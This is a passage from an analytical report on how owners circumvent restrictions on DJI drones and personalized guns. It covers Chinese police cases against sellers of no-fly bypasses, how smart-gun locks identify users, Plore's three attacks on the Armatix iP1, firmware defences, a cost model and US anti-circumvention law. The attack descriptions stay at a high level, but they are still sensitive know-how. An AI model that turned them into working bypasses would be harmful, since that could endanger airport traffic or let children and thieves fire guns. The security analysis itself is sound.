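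An owner can use ArduPilot or PX4 as the replacement software. Both can run in simulation on an ordinary computer (More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho, 2026, *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*), so a builder can find many mistakes before risking an aircraft. The method is still slow because somebody has to fit and adjust the new controller on every drone.

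### How one person's bypass becomes a product

A software bypass spreads much faster because it is a class break, meaning it works on every drone of the same design. Finding one takes considerable skill, but a buyer needs only a copy of the program and perhaps some help installing it.

Three cases that Shanghai police announced in June 2026 show how the work of removing drone restrictions was divided up. 俞 (2026) reports in *无人机闯入浦东机场管制空域，“黑飞”背后衍生黑灰产业链* that a man surnamed Li, who had professional computing skills, wrote phone and computer programs that removed the restrictions on DJI drones. He sold them more than 400 times through an online shop in Guangzhou, taking in more than 50,000 yuan, or roughly 125 yuan a sale, and installed and adjusted them for buyers remotely.

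A man surnamed Liu, who ran an aerial photography company, bought bypass software from foreign websites to attract customers. He used it on more than 40 drones belonging to his company, friends and clients. One buyer can unlock many drones, as Liu did, so Li's 400 sales may have affected far more than 400 aircraft.

Police say the third man, surnamed Qian, only flew a drone, which he had bought online already modified. They say he took it into the controlled airspace of Pudong, one of Shanghai's two main airports, several times between September 2024 and July 2025, and they described this as a direct threat to planes using the runways. No court had yet convicted any of the men, but the details in the police accounts are consistent. If they are accurate, Qian did not need to understand the drone's software to fly it there.

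Even someone who sells unlocked drones doesn't need to know how to unlock them. *深圳公安连查多起无人机违规飞行，全链条重拳整治“黑飞”* (覃, 2026) describes a seller named Hu, who appears to be the same Hu the Shenzhen court sentenced. He sold 15 unlocked drones and had paid other people to do some of the unlocking.

All of these cases come from China, where DJI's blocks still stop an unmodified drone. American pilots have had much less reason to buy a bypass since DJI dropped its blocks in the United States.

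### Bypasses that DJI shut down

DJI has closed some of these routes. Schiller's team reported all 16 flaws to the company before publishing, and DJI fixed them all. It also took steps against an undocumented command that replaced the values in a drone's tracking broadcast with the word "fake", and the command no longer worked on the latest model. Its 2017 updates disabled at least some of the bypasses then in circulation, although Finisterre's objection suggests they missed others.

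For each of these fixes, DJI knew exactly what the flaw was and could replace the faulty software. Researchers who report a flaw privately tell DJI what to fix, but someone selling a bypass has every reason to keep the flaw secret. Replacing the software also depends on the owner. All the bypasses relied on something the owner controls, such as the position signal, the choice of app or the decision to install an update, and an owner who has paid for a bypass is unlikely to install an update that removes it.

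DJI cannot fully withdraw its old software. In 2017 it took vulnerable firmware off its servers to stop owners going back to it, but it could not delete the copies they had already saved. Nine years later, RedFly's developer started from an old version of DJI's software. Improving the current app won't affect RedFly unless DJI also makes its drones reject the older one. DJI announced no such change in its reply to the newspaper, but it told users not to download RedFly and warned them of crashes, collisions and legal liability.

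The police have gone after sellers instead. In November 2026 Shanghai police detained a man surnamed Wang, whom they had fined a year earlier for flying in controlled airspace. According to IT之家's *网络下载“破解禁飞”外挂后转手售卖牟利，上海警方抓获嫌疑人* (2026), he had downloaded a bypass program in October and resold it at a mark-up on a social media platform. 快科技's *男子卖破解禁飞外挂被行拘！上海警方查获无人机破解软件* (2026) adds that he offered buyers installation lessons and remote support. Detaining him ended his sales, but he had not written the program, and other people could still download it from the same source.

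## How personalized guns recognise a user and how they have been defeated

A personalized gun has to recognise its user in the time it takes to pick it up and fire, possibly in the dark and with wet hands, whereas a drone can take a second or so to check its position and the pilot will hardly notice. Mistakes can be fatal, because the gun may fail to fire when its owner is attacked or may fire for a child.

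### From grip to shot

When sensors in the Biofire pistol's grip detect a hand, a fingerprint reader and a face camera check for an enrolled user. The electronics then unlock the firing system for that user, the trigger fires the gun, and the gun locks again when it leaves the hand. Sim (2025), in *Are You Going to Buy Biofire's Smart Gun?*, counts seven sensors that detect whether someone has control of the pistol. According to Biometric Update's *Biofire will avoid triggering regulation as biometric 'Smart Gun' reaches pre-orders*, the pistol stays unlocked until the user puts it down, so the user doesn't have to repeat the check for every shot.

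RECOIL's *Biofire the World's First Smart Gun* describes this pistol as "fire-by-wire", meaning that the trigger works electronically. Most other designs are ordinary guns with an added part that blocks firing. Greene explains that once the electronics have identified the user, they typically power a circuit that moves this part aside. Designers have moved the part with small motors, solenoids (coils that pull a metal plunger) and piezoelectric devices, which change shape when a voltage is applied.

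The Armatix iP1, a German .22 calibre pistol, uses an electromagnet to release a block on the firing pin. If the pistol's accompanying watch isn't nearby, the block stays in place and pulling the trigger produces only a click, according to Forgotten Weapons, a website about firearms history.

Designers also have to decide when the gun should lock again. Safe Gun Technology, a company in Georgia, built a prototype shotgun that reads a fingerprint once and then stays armed while a hand presses on the grip. If the pressure stops for more than a second, the shotgun locks. The delay lets a user shift their hold, but it also gives someone who snatches the gun a second to grip it. The iP1 contacts the watch each time the user squeezes the trigger, according to International Business Times UK.

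### Guns that recognise a watch or a ring

The iP1 and the Sentry, an American pistol, identify their users by radio-frequency identification (RFID). A reader in the gun sends out a signal, and a chip in something the user wears replies with a code. RFID works through gloves and dirt, which can block a fingerprint reader.

An RFID gun recognises a watch or ring, whoever is wearing it. Greene points out that owners have to remember to carry the watch or ring and that a thief can use it to fire the gun. Adding a PIN to the watch or ring would make stealing it less useful.

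The iP1 is meant to fire only within about a foot of its watch, according to WRAL TechWire. This limit can fail even when nothing is stolen. If an attacker grabs the pistol in a struggle, it could easily still be close enough to the watch on the owner's wrist to fire. If the owner wears the watch on the left wrist and shoots with the right arm stretched out, the pistol might be too far from the watch to work.

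The Sentry has a shorter range and fires only when the ring on the shooter's hand is very close to the gun, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Baldwin City firearms company reaches deal to begin selling its first product*. Free State Firearms, a Kansas company formerly called SmartGunz, builds the system into a 1911, a pistol design more than a century old. An earlier version, announced in 2021, had the chip in a glove instead of a ring and also required the user to press a safety lever in the grip.

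Free State Firearms sells the Sentry to the public and to police. Police Magazine's *Texas Sheriff's Office Deploys RFID-Based User-Authenticated Firearm for Prisoner Transport Operations* (2026) carries the company's announcement that a sheriff's office is using it to move prisoners. This use suits the technology because the officer knows in advance when to put on the ring, and the main danger is a prisoner grabbing the gun. A homeowner woken at night would have to find the ring before using the gun, or sleep with it on.

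### Guns that recognise a finger or a face

Lodestar Technology of Chattanooga, Tennessee, launched the LNK9, a 9mm gun, in March 2026. It has a fingerprint reader in the grip and stores up to 50 prints. Users can enter a PIN on three buttons below the reader if they are wearing gloves or have blood on their fingers. Owners add and remove users through a phone app that connects to the gun by Bluetooth, according to Thinking Afield's *Lodestar Technology Introduces the LNK9 User-Authorized 9mm Platform*.

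With three buttons, a four-press code has 81 possible sequences and a six-press code has 729. A patient child could try all 81, so the PIN needs to be long or the gun needs to limit wrong guesses. Women's Outdoor News' *LNK9*, an article from a website that promotes the gun in partnership with Lodestar, notes that anyone who learns the PIN can use the gun.

The LNK9 needs charging every day, or every five days if the owner switches on a "deep sleep" mode. A light on the bottom of the grip flashes yellow when the battery is low and pink when the gun fails to recognise a user, according to Women's Outdoor News' *Learning the Lights of the LNK9* (2026). Its writer spent a day at the range with the gun's designer and reports that every gun recognised the prints enrolled on it, but does not say how many attempts were made.

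Either the fingerprint reader or the face camera can unlock the Biofire pistol, so a user wearing gloves or a mask can still unlock it. The camera uses its own infrared light and, according to Biofire's founder Kai Kloepfer, works well in the dark.

The New Jersey Institute of Technology received about $4 million from the US Justice Department for a gun that uses pressure sensors in the grip to recognise a person by how their grasp changes as they take hold of it. Nobody sells a gun that works this way.

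According to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board, three personalized handguns were on sale in June 2026, and none of their makers had disclosed how many they had sold.

| Gun | How it recognises the user | Price | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | RFID ring | $1,895 to $3,495 | On sale through a few dealers; in use at one Texas sheriff's office |
| LNK9 | Fingerprint or PIN | $994.99 | On sale from the maker; Lodestar had applied for approval in Maryland |
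| Biofire Smart Gun | Fingerprint or face | From $1,499 | On sale from the maker; approved in Maryland and California |

Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market* gives the LNK9's launch price as $979.99, while Women's Outdoor News lists the gun at $1,399.

The iP1 is no longer on the market, and it is unclear whether it was ever sold in the United States. The Maryland board believes Armatix never sold it there, and Forgotten Weapons thinks the only American examples were for marketing and demonstrations. But Fortune's *Smart guns* (2015) describes a dealer who was selling it through a website. New Jersey's attorney general decided in late 2014 that it did not meet the technical requirements of the state's smart gun law.

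### False rejection and false acceptance

A fingerprint reader never gets exactly the same image twice, because the finger lands at a different angle or is drier than last time. The software therefore scores how closely the new image resembles the stored one and unlocks the gun if the score is high enough. Raising the required score makes the gun less likely to unlock for a stranger (a false acceptance) but more likely to stay locked for its owner (a false rejection).

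A second sensor can improve this trade-off. Suppose that a fingerprint reader and a face camera each wrongly reject the owner 5% of the time and wrongly accept a stranger 0.1% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real gun. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the results depend on whether the gun needs one match or two:

| Rule | False rejection | False acceptance |
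|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor can unlock the gun | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.2% |
| Both sensors must match | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% |

If the owner picks up the gun 10,000 times, a gun with one sensor fails to unlock 500 times, while a gun that unlocks when either of two sensors recognises the owner fails 25 times. However, the two-sensor gun also unlocks for 20 strangers in 10,000, up from 10. This seems like a good trade-off for home defence, and Biofire uses this rule.

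The calculated rate is too low if the same conditions defeat both sensors. In cold weather a person might wear gloves and a scarf over the face, and a dead battery shuts down the whole system. If conditions like these occur in 1% of pickups, the gun will refuse its owner at least 1% of the time, four times the calculated rate.

Each additional enrolled print also makes a false match more likely. If a stranger's finger has a 0.1% chance of matching any one stored print, and the comparisons are independent, it has a 4.9% chance of matching at least one of 50. A stranger who tries all ten fingers has about a 39% chance. A maker can lower these chances by requiring a closer match, but the gun will then reject its owner more often. A household can also reduce the risk by enrolling fewer fingers.

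### How reliable the lock has to be

Police officers have cared most about false rejection. A survey that Sandia National Laboratories published in 1996 drew more than 300 responses, and concerns about reliability were almost three times as common as any other. Sandia responded by requiring that smart gun technology not significantly reduce a firearm's reliability.

The National Institute of Justice's 2016 specifications for police pistols allow at most one malfunction in 2,000 rounds. The institute took most of its figures from the government's existing orders for ordinary pistols, so any false rejections by the lock count toward the same limit that conventional guns already meet.

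To check this, testers fire 10,000 rounds from each of six pistols, with no more than 30 malfunctions allowed across all 60,000 rounds. For 1,000 of the rounds from each pistol, the tester draws from a holster, fires once and starts again, so the lock has to recognise the user in 6,000 separate draws. At the illustrative false rejection rate of 0.25%, the lock would fail to recognise the user about 15 times, which is half the number of malfunctions allowed from all causes. A single sensor with a 5% rate would fail about 300 times.

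The specifications set several other conditions for the lock:

- It must work in either hand, with or without gloves, and with the gun in any orientation.
- It must not add any time to drawing and firing.
- It must not make a sound or show a visible signal, although it must covertly tell the officer when the pistol is ready.
- It must last for 10,000 rounds without failing from wear or damage, as must any watch or ring that goes with it.

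The tests also cover heat, cold, blowing dust, immersion in salt water and radio interference. The lock requirements set no maximum false acceptance rate.

Makers have published few reliability figures. Kodiak Industries, a Utah company, reported an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the fingerprint lock on its Intelligun, which it said was lower than the expected rate for the pistol itself. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate. Greene found no public data on the overall reliability of any personalized gun, and the Maryland board believes Kodiak never sold the Intelligun.

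Prototypes built with federal money performed badly or were tested too little. Colt's two were too unreliable and fragile for serious test firing. Smith & Wesson received about $3.7 million and delivered two of the 50 prototypes it had proposed. FN Manufacturing fired 1,500 rounds from three prototypes and had one mechanical problem, but the system that recognised the user behaved erratically. Even 1,500 rounds without a problem would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 500.

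Opponents of smart guns have cited a failure rate of 20%, but PolitiFact traced the figure to an analysis of fingerprint readers that was then about 15 years old. Stephen Teret, a Johns Hopkins professor who supports the technology, told the site that finding a true rate was an "almost unanswerable question".

Biofire had not published failure rates when it began taking orders in 2023, but Kloepfer promised to give them to customers before asking for any non-refundable final payment. That April, a Biofire prototype failed to fire twice during a demonstration for Reuters. Two failures do not establish a failure rate, and the finished pistol may well be more reliable, but they show why the company's own demonstrations are not enough to judge its reliability.

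### Plore's three attacks

In July 2017 an American electrical engineer who uses the name Plore showed three ways to defeat the iP1 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *Popping a Smart Gun* (Plore, 2017) called the pistol one of the only smart guns for sale in the world. Plore had studied it for about six months with instruments that cost thousands of dollars, but the tools for all three attacks cost less than $50.

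One attack let the gun fire when its watch was too far away. Armatix's designers had assumed that the gun and the watch could exchange the right signals only when they were close together, but Plore found a way to carry the signals further. The gun was supposed to work only within about a foot of the watch. International Business Times UK reports that the attack extended this range to as much as 12 feet.

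In another attack, Plore used a device that completely blocked the iP1's radio exchange. The gun stays locked when that exchange fails, so its owner could not fire it. The designers had assumed that the channel would be clear when the owner needed it, but the iP1 shares its frequency with household devices such as baby monitors and cordless phones, so interference can also be accidental.

The National Institute of Justice's rule for jammed police pistols would have let the iP1's owner fire the gun when its radio link was jammed, but it would also have let a thief fire it by jamming the link. Armatix could have avoided this tradeoff only by making the link harder to jam or by identifying the user without radio.

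In the third attack, Plore fired the gun with no watch present by releasing the block on the firing pin from outside the gun. The designers had assumed that only the gun's own electronics could release it. Plore sent no code and did not alter the weapon, so a better code would not have stopped the attack. The materials cost $15, and the gun cost about $1,500.

This attack is the most damaging of the three because it is a class break. Plore needed no earlier contact with the particular gun, so the same materials should work on any iP1. A similar weakness was already known in FN's prototype. Greene had reported in 2013 that blunt force could override its blocking pin and let an unauthorised person fire it. Plore, who had previously broken into electronic safes, told WRAL TechWire that the attack on the gun was "conceptually" the same.

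Armatix did not dispute the findings. It said the attacks were possible in specific situations with particular equipment, which nobody would be carrying in the heat of the moment. It also said it had known of the vulnerabilities and would use what it had learned from the iP1 in its next system. At a symposium that summer, two smart gun makers called such hacks a "nuisance", according to a CNET report quoted in *Smart gun advocates don't worry about hacked firearms* (2017), a post by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA.

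### Whether a few minutes' delay is enough

Readers of Schneier on Security (2017), a blog by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, argued about how much the attacks mattered. One asked what the lock was supposed to protect against, since an attacker who needs five minutes to prepare could use that time to get an ordinary gun ready. On this view, a lock that resists attack for a few minutes is good enough, and the jamming attack is much more serious than either of the attacks that fire the gun.

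This argument is persuasive for a struggle and mostly persuasive for a child. A young child who finds an iP1 in a bedside drawer will not know about Plore's work or have the right materials. The weakness in FN's prototype would worry a parent more, since a child might bang the gun on the floor without trying to defeat the lock.

The argument is much weaker for theft, and International Business Times UK objected that Armatix's reply ignored it. A thief is in no hurry, and the delay happens only once, because anyone who has learned the trick can repeat it. Another reader of Schneier's blog thought ordinary criminals would not carry radio equipment in case they came across a smart gun, but could imagine them using the third attack on a stolen one.

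A personalized gun with a defeated lock can be more dangerous than an ordinary gun if the owner stores it less securely. Members of the Maryland board worried that personalized guns would give owners a false sense of security, and noted that Biofire's marketing shows its pistol sitting in the open in a living room. An owner who leaves a personalized pistol out, but would have kept an ordinary one in a safe, is relying on the lock instead of the safe. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the lock works and how reliably the owner would have used the safe.

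### The security of the guns on sale

The Maryland board's list of evaluations omits Plore's talk, although a buyer can learn more from it about how such a lock can fail than from anything the board cites. The talk does not show whether the newer guns have the same weaknesses, because each works differently.

The Sentry is the most similar to the iP1 because it also relies on a radio exchange with something the user wears. Greene says interference is less likely at very short range, and an attacker would have to get closer to the ring to pick up its signal. But the ring can still be stolen, and the Maryland board concluded that the Sentry's "basic RFID solutions" do not provide robust personalization. The security of its blocking part is unknown.

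The LNK9 does not need a radio signal to fire, so jamming should not stop a user whose finger or PIN it accepts. Its phone app may be a target, because anyone who controlled the owner's phone could perhaps enrol their own finger. Lodestar stores fingerprints locally and does not use a remote server to approve users.

It is unclear whether the owner can disable the gun if it is stolen. Women's Outdoor News writes that the owner can "easily disable it" from the app, but according to Biometric Update, Lodestar stresses that the gun cannot be disabled remotely. Both could be right if the app works only within Bluetooth range, but then it would be little help once the thief was out of range.

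Biofire's pistol has no radio link, which rules out the first two of Plore's attacks. The third is harder to rule out from published descriptions. Biofire emphasises that its fire control is encrypted, but Plore got past the iP1's electronics without breaking any encryption. A tester would need to know what physically prevents the Biofire from firing and whether someone could move or bypass it, first with the gun assembled and then with it taken apart. Maryland board members also feared that tampering with an electronic firing system could make a pistol fire automatically, which would make it more dangerous than an ordinary one.

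No American authority requires such a test. According to NBC News' *America's first biometric 'smart gun' is finally here. Will it work?*, a 1972 law exempts firearms from federal product safety rules, and the industry has no standard for testing biometric weapons. Biofire says its sensors are far more reliable than a smartphone's because people hold a gun more consistently. That is plausible, but a maker can sell a personalized gun without publishing either of its error rates or letting outsiders try to defeat the lock.

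## How makers protect restrictions from the owner

Makers have five main technical defences against owners who want to remove a restriction: signed firmware, verified start-up, refusal to install older versions, tamper detection and server checks. All five protect the software that applies the restriction, so they do little against someone who feeds a sensor a false signal or moves a part by hand. For example, Plore fired the iP1 without changing its code.

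### Signed firmware and verified start-up

To sign firmware, the maker runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes. The maker then uses a secret key to produce a signature for that number. Every device stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If an owner deletes the no-fly check from the code, the signature no longer matches and the device will not install the file.

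Encryption, unlike signing, hides the code. People who had DJI's leaked encryption keys could read its firmware, but the keys alone did not let them sign a changed version. Signing does not protect anything the maker forgot to sign, such as the patch files that Schiller's team found on the radio chip, and it does not protect against flaws in the genuine firmware.

If a device checks signatures only when it installs an update, an owner can bypass the check by using a chip programmer to write altered code directly to the memory chip. Verified start-up, also called secure boot, checks signatures every time the device starts. A small program permanently built into the processor checks the signature of the next program to load, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the flight software. If a check fails, the device does not start.

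The first program is a weak point because nobody can replace it if it has a flaw. The checks also happen only at start-up, so an owner who exploits a bug in the running software can change what it does until the next restart.

sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a critical review of the security audits that DJI publishes, accepts that the company's verified start-up is real. It also accepts that DJI's drones have a protected area of the processor for sensitive code, and a separate digital certificate for each device.

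### Refusing older versions

An old version of the firmware still has a valid signature, so a device that only checks signatures will accept it, along with its known flaws. To prevent this, some processors contain a counter that can only go up, often a row of fuses that the software burns out one at a time. Each firmware version carries a number, and the device rejects any version whose number is below the counter.

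A counter like this would stop an owner from reinstalling a copy of DJI's firmware saved before the 2017 fixes. It has no effect on an owner who never installs the update that raises the counter. It also prevents honest owners from returning to an earlier version when an update spoils a feature they rely on.

### Tamper detection

Some devices have a switch under the case or a mesh of fine wires around the main chip. If someone opens the case or cuts the mesh, the device erases its secret keys and stops working. The designer must keep a hard knock or an ordinary repair from triggering the erasure, which is difficult for a drone that may crash several times a year.

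DJI does not seem to have done much to protect against physical tampering. Its encryption module has a US government certificate at the lowest of four levels, which, as sUAS News points out, requires essentially no physical tamper resistance.

Apps can also check whether someone has altered their code, attached a debugger or taken full control of the phone. But an owner with full control of the phone can alter the code that does the checking.

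### Server checks

A server check moves the decision about what a device may do to a computer that the owner does not control. The device sends the server proof of its identity and of the software it is running, signed with a key stored inside its processor. If the software is genuine, the server sends back a permission that expires after, say, a month. If the software has been altered, the server does not renew the permission. The maker can also block a single device, or notice that two drones are using the same serial number.

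Requiring devices to regularly renew their permission to run through the maker's servers may be the hardest defence for an owner to defeat, but it is also the most demanding for everyone else. A pilot may need to fly for weeks where there is no signal. Making the permission last longer helps that pilot, but it also lets altered devices run for longer. If the maker closes its servers, every device eventually stops working. The maker could also refuse permission to all of an army's devices in wartime.

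Some customers won't accept any connection to the maker. According to sUAS News, DJI and the US Interior Department developed a special edition of DJI's drones with no Wi-Fi, no over-the-air updates and a permanent setting that keeps data off the internet. These drones could not pass a regular server check.

### How little a cheap drone may have

Holy Stone makes inexpensive drones for first-time flyers. More and colleagues tried to copy the firmware from three of its models without removing the memory chip, using a low-cost USB programmer and clips that grip the chip's pins. About 75% of their attempts with small hook clips succeeded on two of the models, the HS175D and the HS720. All successful copies from the same model were identical.

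The researchers then looked for encryption by measuring how random the data was. Encrypted data scores close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte. The HS175D's firmware averaged 6.6, which is high, but a standard tool recognised compressed files that anyone can unpack. The chip held the whole system, from the program that starts the drone to its Linux operating system. The researchers detected no encryption or signing on either model.

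The HS175D also had a working debug port, a connection that engineers use during development. The port had no read protection, so the team could read the flight controller's internal memory through it. The drone's main processor supports a protected area for sensitive code, but the maker had stored that area's software unencrypted on the same readable chip.

The team's copies of the firmware from the third model, the HS360S, differed from one another, and the one they kept was about 90% blank. It is therefore unknown how well that model protects its firmware.

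The researchers did not write altered software back to the drones or test whether the drones check software as it runs or block older versions. A check elsewhere in the hardware could still reject altered code, although they found no signatures for it to use. They also studied only three models from one company, which can't represent every cheap drone. But if other makers do the same, the main obstacle for an owner who wants to remove a restriction is understanding the code.

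### Protection against outsiders

Many of these defences also protect the owner. Signed firmware stops a stranger from planting spyware on a drone, and an authenticated radio link stops a stranger from taking it over in flight. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) note in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* that the messages controlling ArduPilot drones are not encrypted or authenticated by default, so an outsider can inject commands. An owner can fix this by setting a key that only the owner knows, but a maker who wants to protect a usage restriction has to keep the key from the owner.

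A good result against outsiders therefore may not show how well a device resists its owner. For example, the American security company OnDefend tested two drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, with their controllers and apps, from October 2025 to March 2026 for its *DJI Security Assessment* (2026). It found ten low risks but no medium, high or critical ones. It also listed thirteen "observations", its term for behaviour that does not amount to a vulnerability.

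DJI released the results on 28 May 2026 (DroneXL, 2026) and reissued its announcement on 4 June. DJI had commissioned the work and was using it to contest the US Federal Communications Commission's decision to put the company on its list of national security risks.

OnDefend investigated whether the drones sent data outside the United States, contained backdoors, or had security weaknesses that would affect their use. Its "drone manipulation" tests covered hijacking and disruption. OnDefend reports no test of whether an owner could remove flight limits, and does not mention geofences, no-fly zones or height limits.

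Some of the tests are still relevant to owners. The team tried to jailbreak the controllers (take full control of them), install older software and modify the firmware. It reports that all attempts to jailbreak the controllers or change their firmware failed. That would make some bypasses harder, but DJI has kept the map of zones on the aircraft, rather than the controller, since the Phantom 4 and Mavic series.

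The testers got past the self-protection in both DJI apps, DJI Fly and Pilot 2. OnDefend rated this an observation, which is reasonable if the concern is foreign spying, because a spy would first need access to the owner's device. But an owner already has that access, and getting past the self-protection is a natural first step towards making an altered app such as RedFly.

Even a direct test might have had few restrictions to remove, because OnDefend used drones from ordinary US stock, and DJI had replaced its US no-fly blocks with warnings nine months before the testing began.

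The good result against outsiders also has limits, and OnDefend warns that one assessment cannot measure future security. *CVE-2026-78306* (CERT.hr, August 2026), a notice from Croatia's computer emergency team, lists 16 DJI models, including the Air 3S, that accepted certain Bluetooth commands without authentication. Someone within range could change the drone's Wi-Fi password, join its network and possibly send it flight commands. DJI needed to issue new firmware to fix the flaw.

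### What a bypass costs each owner

A simple model helps to compare the defences. An owner has a reason to circumvent a restriction when

B > P + q · L + r · V

where B is the benefit to the owner in money, P is the price of the bypass, q is the chance of being caught, L is the fine, r is the chance of ruining the device, and V is what the device is worth.

If N users share the cost F of developing a bypass, each pays about F/N. If development costs $50,000, each of 10,000 users would pay $5, but each of ten users would pay $5,000.

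Suppose that a bypass costs $5, that it ruins one $1,000 drone in every 100, and that the police catch one user in 1,000 and fine that person $5,000. The expected cost is $5 + $5 + $10 = $20, so an owner who values the flight at $30 will go ahead. (These figures are illustrative.) The maker and the authorities could respond in several ways:

- If better defences double the cost of developing the bypass, the expected cost rises only to $25, and the owner still flies.
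- If an update stops the bypass from working for all but 1,000 users, each pays $50. The expected cost is now $65, and the owner gives up.
- If the police catch one user in 100, the expected cost is also $65.

Raising the development cost does little while many people can share it. Each defence affects the model differently:

| Defence | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and verified start-up | Raise F | The attacker has to find a flaw and can't simply edit a file |
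| Refusal of older versions | Lowers N | Updated devices can't return to a version with a known flaw |
| Separate keys for each device | Lower N | A key extracted from one device does not work on another |
| Server checks and Remote ID | Raise q | The maker or the police can identify the device |
| Tamper detection that erases keys | Raises r | A mistake can leave the device useless |

Real prices can differ greatly from F/N. A seller with no competitors can charge more, as the Russian sellers did at first in 2017. Once someone gives a bypass away, its price is zero, however much it cost to develop. Sold copies can also be cheap, such as RedFly's at under two dollars. Physical work, such as replacing the flight controller, adds a cost that sharing does not reduce.

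Strengthening a restriction stops helping once removing it costs more than getting an equally useful machine without one. ArduPilot, which lets the owner control the geofence, runs on more than a million vehicles, according to Konapalli and colleagues. If building or buying an ArduPilot drone costs less than removing the restriction from an equally useful DJI drone, making DJI's drones harder to alter will only lead a determined owner to use ArduPilot instead.

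The model also leaves out people whose decisions don't depend on the price of a bypass. A child with a locked pistol doesn't consider that price, and an army at war may value a bypass so highly that no realistic price or fine would deter it.

### American law on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the US copyright code, which Congress added in 1998 to fight digital piracy, makes it unlawful to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is normally copyrighted, so the law can protect a lock on a drone or a pistol as well as one on a film.

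The law against breaking digital locks protects the maker's code rather than airports. An owner who breaks the firmware's protection only to improve the camera may violate it. But preventing the drone from determining its position may let an owner fly into a no-fly zone without breaking any digital lock.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Those in force, published in the Federal Register (2024), let owners of consumer devices break a lock when they need to in order to diagnose, maintain or repair the device. The rule defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them, so removing a no-fly zone or a fingerprint check would not count as repair.

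The proposal behind the repair exemption originally covered modification too, according to IP Update's *US Copyright Office Expands Rights to Repair Software-Enabled Devices*. Today the exemption for "lawful modification" applies only to land vehicles and boats. It lets a farmer break a software lock to modify a tractor, but it doesn't cover a crop-spraying drone.

Owners of commercial equipment may not even have the right to break a lock for repairs. The general repair exemption covers devices designed mainly for consumers, which might not include the Matrice 4E. In 2024 supporters asked to extend it to industrial equipment, but they succeeded only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, according to IP Update's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*.

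Security researchers have their own exemption. They must use a lawfully acquired device or have the owner's permission, work in a setting designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The exemption would probably cover work like Plore's on the iP1, but it does not protect researchers from other laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Copyright Office declined to add an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, such as tests for bias.

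Another exemption covers video games whose makers have shut down the servers that authenticate them. No equivalent exemption covers a drone that stops working because its maker closed a server, unless getting it to work again counts as repair.

These exemptions apply only to the act of circumvention. Other parts of section 1201 deal with "trafficking", which means making or supplying products and services for breaking locks (Federal Register, 2021). An owner may therefore have the right to break a lock even though nobody can legally sell them the tool. In the cost model, this lowers N. If each owner had to develop a bypass alone, each would pay the full $50,000. In practice the law has less effect, because people can download tools from sellers abroad.

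The current exemptions run until October 2027. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office said that the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, intended to recommend renewing all of them except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Supporters of that exemption now have to argue for it again, and the last round of comments closes in March 2027.

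### The right to repair

Supporters of a right to repair object that digital locks stop owners and independent technicians from fixing machines, whatever the maker's reason for the lock. A signature check blocks software the maker hasn't approved, whether the owner wants it to fly over a runway or to replace a faulty part. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Freedom for Hacking!!1* (2026) calls the law's restraints "overreaching" and complains that the public has to apply every three years to recover some control over its own devices. The group, a charity that supports free software, has helped win exemptions for televisions, routers and medical devices.

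Farm machinery is the right-to-repair movement's best-known case. The Federal Trade Commission and several states accused John Deere of breaking competition law by restricting repairs to its equipment. Deere settled in July 2026 (ABC News, *John Deere owners will get right to repair their own equipment*, 2026). The company agreed to give farmers and independent technicians the resources it provides to its authorised dealers (Law360, *FTC, States Settle John Deere Right-To-Repair Case*). Repair advocates welcomed the deal but questioned why the government had not gone to trial (Lipton, *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, 2026).

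Deere's concession suggests a way to allow repair without making circumvention easier. An owner with the dealer's tools does not need to break a lock to make repairs, and the maker can design those tools to fix faults without removing safety limits. But the maker still decides what the tools can do, so this works only if the maker does not use safety as an excuse to keep repair work for itself.

Makers reply that repair exemptions let strangers into software that people's safety depends on. The trade group for medical imaging companies, whose members make scanners and surgical robots, argued in NEMA (2024) that "unauthorized and unregulated" repairers could break into copyrighted software and exploit it for commercial gain. The safety concern is plausible, since a bad repair to a scanner could injure a patient, but section 1201 is a poor way to deal with it because the law makes no distinction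 between locks that protect patients and locks that protect a company's repair business.

In court, the makers relied on copyright, arguing that the software was mainly for repair and maintenance, so repairers who used it were doing nothing new with it. On 1 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the exemption (Law.co, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*, 2026). It found that the makers had cited no evidence for their claim about the software's purpose, and that repairers did not harm the market for the original because they did not keep copies or create competing software.

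Makers of drones and guns have a stronger safety argument against modification than against repair, because an owner who removes a restriction can endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Under the exemption for games consoles, someone who breaks a console's lock to replace its disc drive must restore the lock afterwards. A similar condition for drones and guns would allow repairs but require owners to restore the restriction, although the maker usually could not tell whether they had done so.

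## How often restrictions are circumvented

A circumvention rate is the share of devices, users or attempts in which somebody circumvents a restriction. The Chinese police cases provide only the numerator. Li sold his bypass more than 400 times, but nobody knows how many DJI owners in China wanted to fly where the restrictions blocked them, so the rate is unknown. Researchers in the United States have come closer to measuring a rate by setting up receivers and counting the drones that flew where DJI's firmware should have stopped them.

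### Nineteen days in Tampa

The best direct evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues ran an AeroScope on top of a commercial building in February and March 2018. AeroScope, a receiver made by DJI, picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and records the drone's serial number, position and height. It can't detect other makes, but the researchers put DJI's market share at more than 70%.

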